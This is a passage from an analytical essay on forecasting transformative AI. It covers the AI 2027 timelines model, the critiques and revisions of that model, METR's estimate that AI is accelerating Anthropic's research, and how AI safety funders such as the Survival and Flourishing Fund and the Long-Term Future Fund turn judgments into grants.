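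The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, which explains some of the convergence. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about how soon AI could do such harm. Carlsmith's six steps could not have shown this, because they all had the same deadline. The superforecasters who reviewed his report likewise gave a 6 percent chance of catastrophe by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070, compared with 1 percent for his argument.

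Both exercises found disagreements but mostly failed to resolve them. Finding them is still useful to a funder, who can pay for research on the most likely warnings without waiting for the two sides to agree. The failure to resolve them also suggests that people's estimates don't come only from the reasons they give for each step. Someone who expects the world to cope will lower every probability a little, and can lose an argument about one of them without changing that expectation.

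### Made-up numbers and gut feelings

Carlsmith's six probabilities were guesses, and he defended them as better than phrases such as "significant risk". Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* gave the same reason for asking reviewers for numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander went further in his 2013 essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, arguing that calculating with invented numbers can be more accurate than trusting intuition.

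His example was a breast cancer test. Suppose 1 percent of the women tested have cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. Many doctors guess that a woman with a positive result has about an 80 percent chance of cancer. The right answer is 7.8 percent, because healthy women are so much more common. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease is, and guessed 3 percent instead of 1, would calculate 20 percent, which is still far closer to the right answer than 80.

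She does well because she knows how accurate the test is and how to combine the figures. Carlsmith had to guess every input, and critics dispute how he combined them. Nobody knows whether intuition about AI catastrophe is as badly wrong as the doctors' intuition about the test. Alexander's argument therefore supports trying the calculation, but gives little reason to trust its result over a direct guess.

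Some people who like such calculations advise working out the number and then deciding by intuition, which they hope the exercise has improved. Kokotajlo did something similar when he multiplied the probabilities of his steps to get 44 percent but settled on 65 percent. He could have reached 65 percent without learning anything from the steps. To guard against this, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its questionnaire whether the product of their steps differed from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction.

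## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successors

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later built a model that gives dates, most of them only a few years away. They have revised it several times and usually publish its output alongside their all-things-considered forecasts, the dates they believe after adjusting that output by judgment. Readers can compare the two over a year and a half.

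The model came out in April 2025 in support of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. The team's median forecasts were later than the story's date. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and compared the story to an 80th-percentile fast case. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nearly everyone on the team had put the most likely year in or close to 2027. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the rest thinly over later years would consider it the most likely year but still expect the date to be wrong.

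### Infinity in 45 months

The model was meant to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, defined as an AI as productive as a company's whole programming staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The simpler of its two versions starts from tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and how often AI completes them. If an AI succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, its time horizon is 15 minutes. The best systems had a time horizon of about that length in early 2025.

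Each forecaster then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic, who made the forecast with him, chose a month and a half. They expected the first doubling of the horizon to take 4.5 months. In a little under half of the simulated futures, each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

Two months later, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym worked out what that rule implies. As titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed, the number of months needed for $n$ doublings is

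$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. The table compares this rule with steady doubling from a horizon of 15 minutes:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
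| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement was 80 times Jurkovic's, but under the shrinking rule it delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The starting horizon also matters little under this rule, since an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would still meet Jurkovic's requirement within 45 months. When a reader entered that starting horizon in the project's code, the most common date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the other simulated futures used slower curves.

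As titotal accepted, a curve that reaches infinity can still be a fair approximation for a year or two. The larger problem is that the date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and the model included no uncertainty about that figure. If each doubling took 5 percent less time, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15 percent it would do so after 30.

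AI 2027's best argument for such a curve was that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. If so, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which steady doubling never allows. AI 2027 also claimed that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal replied that the curve goes from 1,000 years to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short for new chips, data or staff to make a difference. AI 2027's argument supports some curve that reaches infinity, but it gives no reason to expect the curve to do so within four years.

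METR's 11 data points were not enough to determine which accelerating curve was right. titotal fitted two such curves to them, and both matched closely, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a few months.

### Errors conceded

Some other faults were in the code and the presentation. The model added a further speed-up to every curve on the assumption that AI would help with AI research. Run backwards, the formula for this speed-up implied that progress was already 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put AI's contribution at 3 to 30 percent. The second version of the model, which the authors preferred, used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, although it appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The authors had also circulated a graph that came from neither version, in which each doubling took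 15 percent less time than the one before, instead of 10 percent less. When new AI systems landed on that graph's line, the authors cited this as weak evidence for their forecast.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland defended entering the dates by hand because a curve fitted freely to the RE-Bench scores levelled off at about 0.5, although known solutions already scored 1, so someone had to choose a higher ceiling. He was right about the ceiling, but the need to choose one means that much of the second version rested on judgment too.

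They also defended publishing the model. They thought it was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see their reasoning, criticise it and build something better, which they challenged critics to do. But a model can be the best of a few and still not be good enough to use. One reader of the exchange cited Paul Samuelson's textbook forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and argued that people would have been better off with no formal model.

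Another risk was that readers would mistake guesses for measurements and be more confident than Lifland himself. He said he had hesitated to add a prominent warning that many of the inputs were guesses, because it might lead people to dismiss a model he considered informative. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning.

### Plans based on a flawed model

Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model. Titotal recommended plans that would work however AI develops, and warned against anything that could go badly wrong if the forecast failed.

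Defenders of the forecast replied that people who ignore it are also acting on a forecast. Someone who keeps paying into a pension and finishes a long degree is implicitly assuming that the world will stay much the same. The defenders considered a few years of lower savings, or a delay in having children, a reasonable hedge. In AI policy, they doubted that any one plan would suit every future, since someone who expects human-level AI within a few years should try to get into government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years should build expertise first.

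Each side is right about some decisions, depending on how hard the decision is to reverse. Suppose a student thinks that by leaving university to work on AI safety, she would gain 10 units of value if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027 and lose 4 if it doesn't. She should leave only if the chance is above 29 percent. In mid-2025, Lifland's updated versions of the model gave a chance of roughly 25 to 40 percent, so a small error in the model could lead her to the wrong choice. If the university will keep her place, and she would therefore lose only 1 unit by being wrong, she should leave if the chance is above 9 percent. Even someone who doubts much of the model could accept that the chance is that high.

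### December 2025: three to five years later

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both versions with a single model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers but need not be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder. The model then estimates how soon AI will match the best researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It also accounts for the computing power that experiments need, because faster programming is of limited use if a company cannot run more experiments.

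With Lifland's central inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerated and in September 2028 if it didn't. The new model gave December 2031. The modelers attributed about one year of the five-year gap from the earlier date to new estimates of the inputs, mainly those about time horizons. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing power for experiments. The remaining two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the programming.

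That last correction was to the part of the model that had given implausible results when titotal ran it backwards. The old formula assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though discoveries get harder to find. The authors had not noticed this assumption. They also found a bug that exaggerated the help AI would give along the way. In June, Lifland had said that they had not looked closely at this part of the critique and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. Publishing the code let an outsider find the weak part within two months, but the authors took another six months to correct it.

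Lifland and Kokotajlo treated the new output differently. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the median was late 2029. His intuition was that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of only a year or two, and he had reason to take it seriously, since he had based a fairly successful 2021 scenario almost entirely on intuition. But he concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median, widening only the range around it.

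Research on formulas and experts generally supports Kokotajlo's restraint, but the formulas in that research had proven records, which this model lacked. He also made a mistake unrelated to the model. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability should usually raise it at once, because his current probability should equal the average of those he expects to hold later.

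### April and August 2026: earlier again

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028 in April, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the faster growth in time horizons and the popularity of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

Judgment also played a part in the change. Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change. Nobody had measured what horizon an automated coder needs, so this part of the change rested on his impression of one system.

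The group knew that this was a weakness, and in August it added two methods that avoid it. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors trusted most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest form has only three inputs. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He expected the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, to double every five months, and thought it would have to reach 19, for a speed-up of 20, before AI could replace the programmers. The time remaining was therefore

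$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The answer depends mostly on the first two inputs. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up, and after a correction the trend in their answers implied that the gain was doubling every 3.5 months. Those figures give nine months, or about May 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up was 1.04, from a METR study in which programmers who found AI useful had been less willing to take part. With that figure and his own doubling time, the date is spring 2030.

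In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Kokotajlo allowed for some exaggeration by choosing a smaller speed-up and slower growth.

The new methods agreed with the old one, which made the authors somewhat more confident. To avoid bias, members of the AI Futures Project had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had already seen the simple speed-up model's results. Kokotajlo's final median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070, according to the chart in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

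The same update settled an ambiguity in the earlier forecasts. Some authors had been forecasting when AI would actually reach a milestone, and others when it could if nobody slowed it down. From then on, they all assumed no slowdown. Some of their earlier disagreement may have come from answering different questions, and nobody had noticed the difference even though every input was written down.

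### November 2026: the speed-up at Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR published evidence that surprised the whole group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. They found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, measured on an index of benchmark scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

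The result depends on how analysts use the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

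A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explained why. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software normally supplies half of the progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving software takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of improvement. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, put the speed-up needed at perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of 12 times.

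Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's figures by taking 80 percent of a doubling in multiplicative terms, which is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. With METR's figure that includes other companies' models, the same calculation gives $1.4^{0.8}$, or about 1.3. That is at the top of the range that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so how surprising the evidence is depends on which of METR's estimates is right.

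The group's forecasts changed a lot between August and November. Its new milestone was the automation of AI research, which requires research taste as well as programming and is the subject of the grant-maker's question. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029, and his co-authors had thought it less likely. In November, they all thought it would probably happen in 2027. The grant-maker's choice changes at 50 percent, so if she had adopted Kokotajlo's forecast, she would have been indifferent between her two grants in August and should have chosen the one-year project in November.

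### Simple extrapolations and the full model

The authors did not rely on the full model alone in November. They also made several simple extrapolations of when AI would replace all human researchers:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
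| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

To get the first date, they discarded every run of the model that did not match METR's finding. This is a normal way to update a model, but here it meant relying on a small and unusual set of runs. A result that a model considers very unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose the group had been 80 percent sure that the model was roughly right, and thought that a speed-up this large would have a 30 percent chance if it was wrong. After seeing one, they should have been only 35 percent sure:

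$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.35$$

The authors looked for mistakes in the model and used the simple methods as a check. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the full model gave a later date.

The simple methods mostly leave out the effect of further automation, so their dates could be too late. The five methods are also less independent than they look, because most rely on data from Anthropic. If its staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, or its models are improving faster on benchmarks than at real research, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

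The extra detail in the full model has usually mattered less than the choice of inputs. In August, Kokotajlo's three-input calculation gave May 2028, only five months later than his combined forecast from the full model, which gave December 2027. Different estimates of the current speed-up and its growth would produce dates three years apart.

The choice of which past data to extend has mattered just as much. As of 2025, METR's long-run trend in time horizons would have reached Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. The faster trend since 2024 would have reached them in mid-2027 and mid-2029. titotal drew both lines to show how many stories could fit the data, but endorsed neither. The faster trend, a straight line on a logarithmic chart, is now much closer to the group's current expectations than the forecast from its improved model of December 2025.

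The full model is more useful than a straight line for finding out why forecasts change. With only a straight line, the group could not have learned that two of the five years added in December came from a mistaken assumption about AI's help, or worked out how unlikely a 1.7-fold speed-up should have been.

### Judging forecasts by other forecasts

It is tempting to ask who has done better so far, the model or its authors. These are the medians they published before METR's report:

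| | Milestone | Lifland's model | Lifland | Kokotajlo's model | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 | – | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | – | January 2030 | December 2027 | November 2027 |

An automated coder should arrive before a superhuman one, and no later than an AI that can do all of a company's research. None of these systems exists yet. If the last of them arrives in 2027, as the authors now expect, Lifland made his forecast less accurate each time he moved the model's date later. In that case, Kokotajlo's intuition in December 2025 was also more accurate than the model, which he trusted more. Lifland's later dates could still prove right if AI research turns out to be much harder to automate than programming, or if METR's estimate is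 too high.

Lifland had defended his caution by saying that his forecast of 2030 had come to look better than the first model's 2028. He was judging both against newer forecasts, including his own, because there was no outcome yet, and by November 2026 the newer forecasts made 2028 look better. If the group's current view is correct, the first model, despite its bug and its curve that went to infinity, was closer than the more careful model that replaced it. Its overestimate of AI's help would then have offset other errors in a way nobody could have known in advance.

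The group's grading of its own scenario changed just as abruptly. In August the group put the overall pace of events at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, with AI's contribution to research among the measures furthest behind. In November it calculated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the forecasters should have expected this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he points out that AI companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's report. On this view, the group trusted its model for too long and gave too little weight to people with inside information. The criticism is fair, though other people who followed the subject closely were also surprised, including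 Greenblatt and METR's own team.

Writing the model down led to faster correction but also to false confidence. An outsider found serious faults in the first version within two months, whereas Cotra's figure for algorithms in the biological anchors model went uncorrected for years, partly for lack of data. The forecasters could identify exactly which assumptions had moved their dates, and because they had published the odds, they could not explain away November's surprise. But in 2025 the model's precision made guesses look like measurements. In August 2026, three calculations that relied on one person's judgment made the group more confident shortly before its largest surprise. Someone making vaguer forecasts might have been just as wrong, but would have had less reason to feel sure.

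The authors now use the result to argue that it is urgent to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI, because they expect it to take over AI research in 2027 and do not think companies are on track to make such a system safe. This advice depends partly on the date, so they have to defend the date as a forecast and not only as an aid to thought. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so it might never be tested if governments or companies followed the advice.

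## How funders of AI safety work use numbers

The AI Futures Project relies on donors, who must decide what a better forecast is worth compared with a laboratory experiment or a campaign for a new law. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn give money away, recommended $2,035,000 for the project. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund bases such sums on several judges' estimates of what each additional dollar would achieve. Two other funders of AI safety, Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, use numbers quite differently.

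### Spreading money across worldviews

Cotra and Carlsmith wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. A date for transformative AI or a probability of catastrophe isn't enough for a funder to decide which research group to support, or how much to give AI safety compared with malaria nets or hen welfare.

In an early essay, Open Philanthropy explained why it does not settle such comparisons with one calculation. GiveWell's top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages could spare more than 200 hens from them per dollar, and if each hen's life was 25 percent better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. A donor should then think the campaigns 10,000 times better than the charity if they value a hen's year as much as a person's, 100 times better if they value it a hundredth as much, and worthless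 if they think hens don't matter.

Following one such estimate leads to extreme choices. The Donor Compass from Rethink Priorities, a research group, scores funds under different moral and empirical assumptions. Under assumptions that are neutral about risk and count all future generations, GiveWell scores about 20,000, while funds that reduce the risk of extinction score around 10³¹, even after a tenfold discount. One fund then receives all of the first $10 million.

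Open Philanthropy chose worldview diversification, which meant putting substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. It used "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Its main argument was that returns diminish. Suppose a funder splits its money equally among ten worldviews, and one share does 5 units of good while the other nine do 1 unit each, for a total of 14. If giving a worldview ten times as much money only doubles the good it does, putting everything into the best one would achieve 10 units.

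The answer reverses if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. The estimates for hens and people differ by far more than that under most assumptions, and Open Philanthropy accepted that its argument works only for worldviews of broadly similar value. It judged them broadly similar because it distrusted the calculations that showed such large differences, which is cluster thinking applied to whole causes. It also argued from fairness that people with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would become rich, that whoever did should give something to the others' causes.

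Numbers played a modest part in choosing individual grants. Where possible, staff compared a grant with giving cash to poor people. Otherwise, they asked questions such as whether the grant would strengthen the community working on the problem. They funded "reasonably strong" grants in the most promising or neglected causes and looked for "very strong" ones elsewhere. When a bar is expressed in words, there is no figure for staff to override or outsiders to dispute. The grants can be large. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which had a January 2026 deadline, described typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

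Open Philanthropy also practised hits-based giving, which means backing projects that will probably fail because one success could be valuable enough to make up for the failures. It said its spending on AI risk would more likely than not achieve nothing. That makes its record hard to check. It hoped for at least one hit if it backed ten very different causes, and said it would treat having none as some evidence of a mistake. But if each cause had an independent 10 percent chance of success, a funder who had chosen well would still see no hits about a third of the time. A hit in AI safety may also go unnoticed, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

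### One dollar at a time

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks for many more numbers. Its method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". In 2025 the fund used the judgments of twelve recommenders, including Nate Soares. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) describes the process from the inside.

Applicants usually first need a quick "speculation grant" from someone on a separate list of trusted people. The recommenders then read the applications and enter a curve for each, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount. Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, are judging three applicants, and enter these values for each successive $100,000:

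| | Ann: 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Ben: 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy group | 7 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Training course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The funder lets Ann allocate $300,000 and Ben $200,000. The computer has them take turns, and each time gives the money to whatever that person values most, counting what the applicant has already received from anyone. The real steps are $1,000, but here they are $100,000:

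| Turn | Recommender | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Laboratory, 1st $100,000 | 10 |
| 2 | Ben | Policy group, 1st $100,000 | 9 |
| 3 | Ann | Laboratory, 2nd $100,000 | 8 |
| 4 | Ben | Training course, 1st $100,000 | 8 |
| 5 | Ann | Laboratory, 3rd $100,000 | 6 |

On the last turn, Ann passes over the policy group because Ben has already given it the $100,000 that she valued at 7, and she values the next $100,000 at only 5. The course gets $100,000 even though Ann thinks it is worthless. If the computer had averaged the two sets of values and funded the best five steps, the policy group would have received $200,000 and the course nothing. Applicants therefore do best to find one enthusiastic champion, as Mowshowitz observed. The fund also includes a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, which accounted for about a tenth of the money in 2025.

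Turn-taking compares each person's values only with that person's other values. Ann could double all of hers without changing the result, so she doesn't need to know how many lives a unit represents. She only needs to rank the possible uses of the next dollar, and ranking is also the task Dawes's simple formulas worked for.

The first simulation is a starting point for discussion. The recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, argue about them and change their curves. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to defer to each. If he moved $100,000 from Ann to Ben in the example, the money would go to the policy group instead of the laboratory. In 2025 he could also adjust the final grants.

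The funder's choices mattered a great deal that year. The fund had expected its "freedom" and "fairness" tracks, with three recommenders each, to direct between $2 million and $4 million apiece. The freedom recommenders, who were to give extra weight to preventing concentrations of power, directed $14 million, while the fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. The funder's estimates of his advisers may therefore be the most influential numbers in the process.

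Storing the judgments as curves also lets the fund reuse them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses simulations of a larger budget to advise other donors. METR would have received $220,000 more if the budget had grown by $5 million, and $1.21 million more if it had grown by $15 million. A committee that had only agreed on a list of grants would have had to meet again to work out these amounts.

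The published results are harder to interpret. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the main track $46,000, but this gap may overstate how much they disagreed. Soares, the institute's president, was on the main track, and recommenders with a conflict of interest may have to stand aside. Some main-track recommenders may also have valued the institute highly but stopped giving because others had already funded it.

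### When the curves are wrong

A curve can also misstate what its author believes. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender in the 2026 round complained that many colleagues misunderstood their own curves. One smart and experienced colleague had entered curves in which money stopped being useful to any applicant after $1.7 million. When the recommender objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. Another participant, who thought this story might be about them, said the original curves had made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. The incident supports both sides of the argument about numbers. The software had applied a funding limit that nobody believed in, but a colleague could see the limit and challenge it.

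An earlier version of the software had a more systematic fault. In 2021 recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and the shape of the curve between them. If value fell in a straight line from 10 to zero at the amount requested, the next dollar for an applicant who had already received $100,000 would be valued at 8 if the applicant had asked for $500,000, but at 5 if the request had been $200,000. Applicants could exploit this by asking for more, as the makers of CDOs had exploited their rating formula. Mowshowitz pointed out publicly that the process rewarded large requests and stories that were easy to follow. In 2024 he saw many applications that asked for far more than the applicants had ever spent. By then recommenders could draw curves in several segments, and he marked down inflated requests.

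Recommenders also have very little time. The 2026 critic was told to spend one hour scoring interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds on each. The fund's organiser replied that recommenders had to skim all 200 or so proposals but form opinions on only 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thought better tools, including AI, had helped a lot that year.

When time is short, people rely on what they already know. Mowshowitz felt most confident when someone he trusted was running or recommending a project, or when he could verify an impressive achievement himself. Such knowledge can be valuable, and an estimate based only on an application form would miss it. But he admitted that relying on it favoured insiders, and that he had tried to correct for this but probably not enough.

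Funders who rely on judgment may also neglect work that is hard to measure. Mowshowitz found it difficult to get people to back abstract mathematics that had a small chance of changing the world, because organisations must keep justifying their existence when they ask for more money. He gave extra weight to groups that other funders would struggle to understand, which he could do only because the S-process let him fund them without persuading a majority.

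Forecasts of when AI would arrive affected Mowshowitz's decisions, though not through a formula. In 2024 he thought powerful AI might come soon, so he favoured spending quickly and put less weight than in 2021 on research that would take years to produce results. He also rated programmes that train new people much lower, partly because time was short and partly because he expected other recommenders to support them. The grant-maker choosing between two grants can say at what probability her choice would change, but a reader of Mowshowitz's curves could not work out which date for AI he had assumed.

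The fund checks some decisions later. After each main round, it refills the budgets of the people who made speculation grants according to how highly the recommenders valued those grants. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 in speculation grants, and the recommenders then thought it should get $289,000. From this the fund can learn whether the recommenders agree with the people who made the grants a few months earlier, but not whether the grants achieved anything. The 2026 critic also complained that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year.

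*Lightcone Commons* (Oliver Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform that drops the value curves but keeps much of the method. Funders and evaluators list the order in which they would spend their money, and the platform divides the cost when several want the same project. Suppose a funder with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000, and one with $1 million would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million for the first round if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving mostly distributes, about $5 million. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, which pays them for work few people have time to do but also gives them a reason to make their recommendations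 sound convincing.

### A score between −5 and 5

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, often to individuals. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, at an average of about $35,000. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to 5. Other managers may then add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold.

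The threshold depends on how much money the fund has. It was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, and by August 2023 a shortage of donations had pushed it to 2.9. If the lead manager scores an application at 4 and two colleagues give it 2 each, the average is 2.67, which would have been enough in June 2023 but not in August. Under the S-process, the lead manager could have funded the project alone.

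Each score records a manager's overall judgment of an application, not an estimate of its value per dollar. Managers mainly try to judge whether an application will clear the threshold, so they don't distinguish carefully between a 4 and a 5. In a discussion of the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one respondent guessed that managers do an explicit rough calculation for 5 to 20 percent of grants, and each manager decides when to do one. The fund combines the managers' scores by a fixed rule, and the averaging removes some of the noise. Dawes's results suggest that managers might gain more by scoring the applicant, the project and the likely benefit separately and adding up the scores.

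Colleagues can outvote the lead manager by adding lower scores. The ARM Fund uses the same scale for AI projects. After the vote, according to *Our grantmaking process*, other reviewers check matters such as charity law, and almost all approved applications pass. Past results can count when somebody applies again. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's invented but representative examples is a computer scientist whose earlier training grant had produced nothing substantial. The fund would support this person's next project only if it had $7.5 million to spend in six months, more than it had spent in any six months before November 2022.

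### How often judges agree

All these methods depend on people who can tell better work from worse. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often safety researchers agree on which work is better. They had an AI write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on it. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

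Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the same discussion. If one of two proposals really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability $p$, independently of each other, they will agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This gives a rough idea of how accurate the judges would have to be to agree as often as they did:

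| Judgments compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | About 50% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 87% |

The results in the first two rows are no better than chance, within the margin of error. Discussion seemed to help only when researchers said they were strongly confident, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The 77 percent is the estimate of human performance in the finished test. Baig and colleagues built that test only from pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, so the figure describes the clear cases, and a funder also has to decide on the others.

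Even the last column may be too generous, because judges who share a prejudice will agree more often without being more accurate. On the other hand, the proposals may have been more alike than real applications because one AI wrote them all, and a grant-maker knows something about the applicant. One reader of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion, though recommenders who have to skim 200 applications are often no better off.

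The result is a reason for caution about the meetings in the S-process. Recommenders who talk to one another may end up with similar curves, but their agreement doesn't show that an independent group would have agreed with them. Mowshowitz regretted that the freedom track's three members could compare notes only with each other, but this separation at least gave Tallinn a second opinion that the main track had not influenced.

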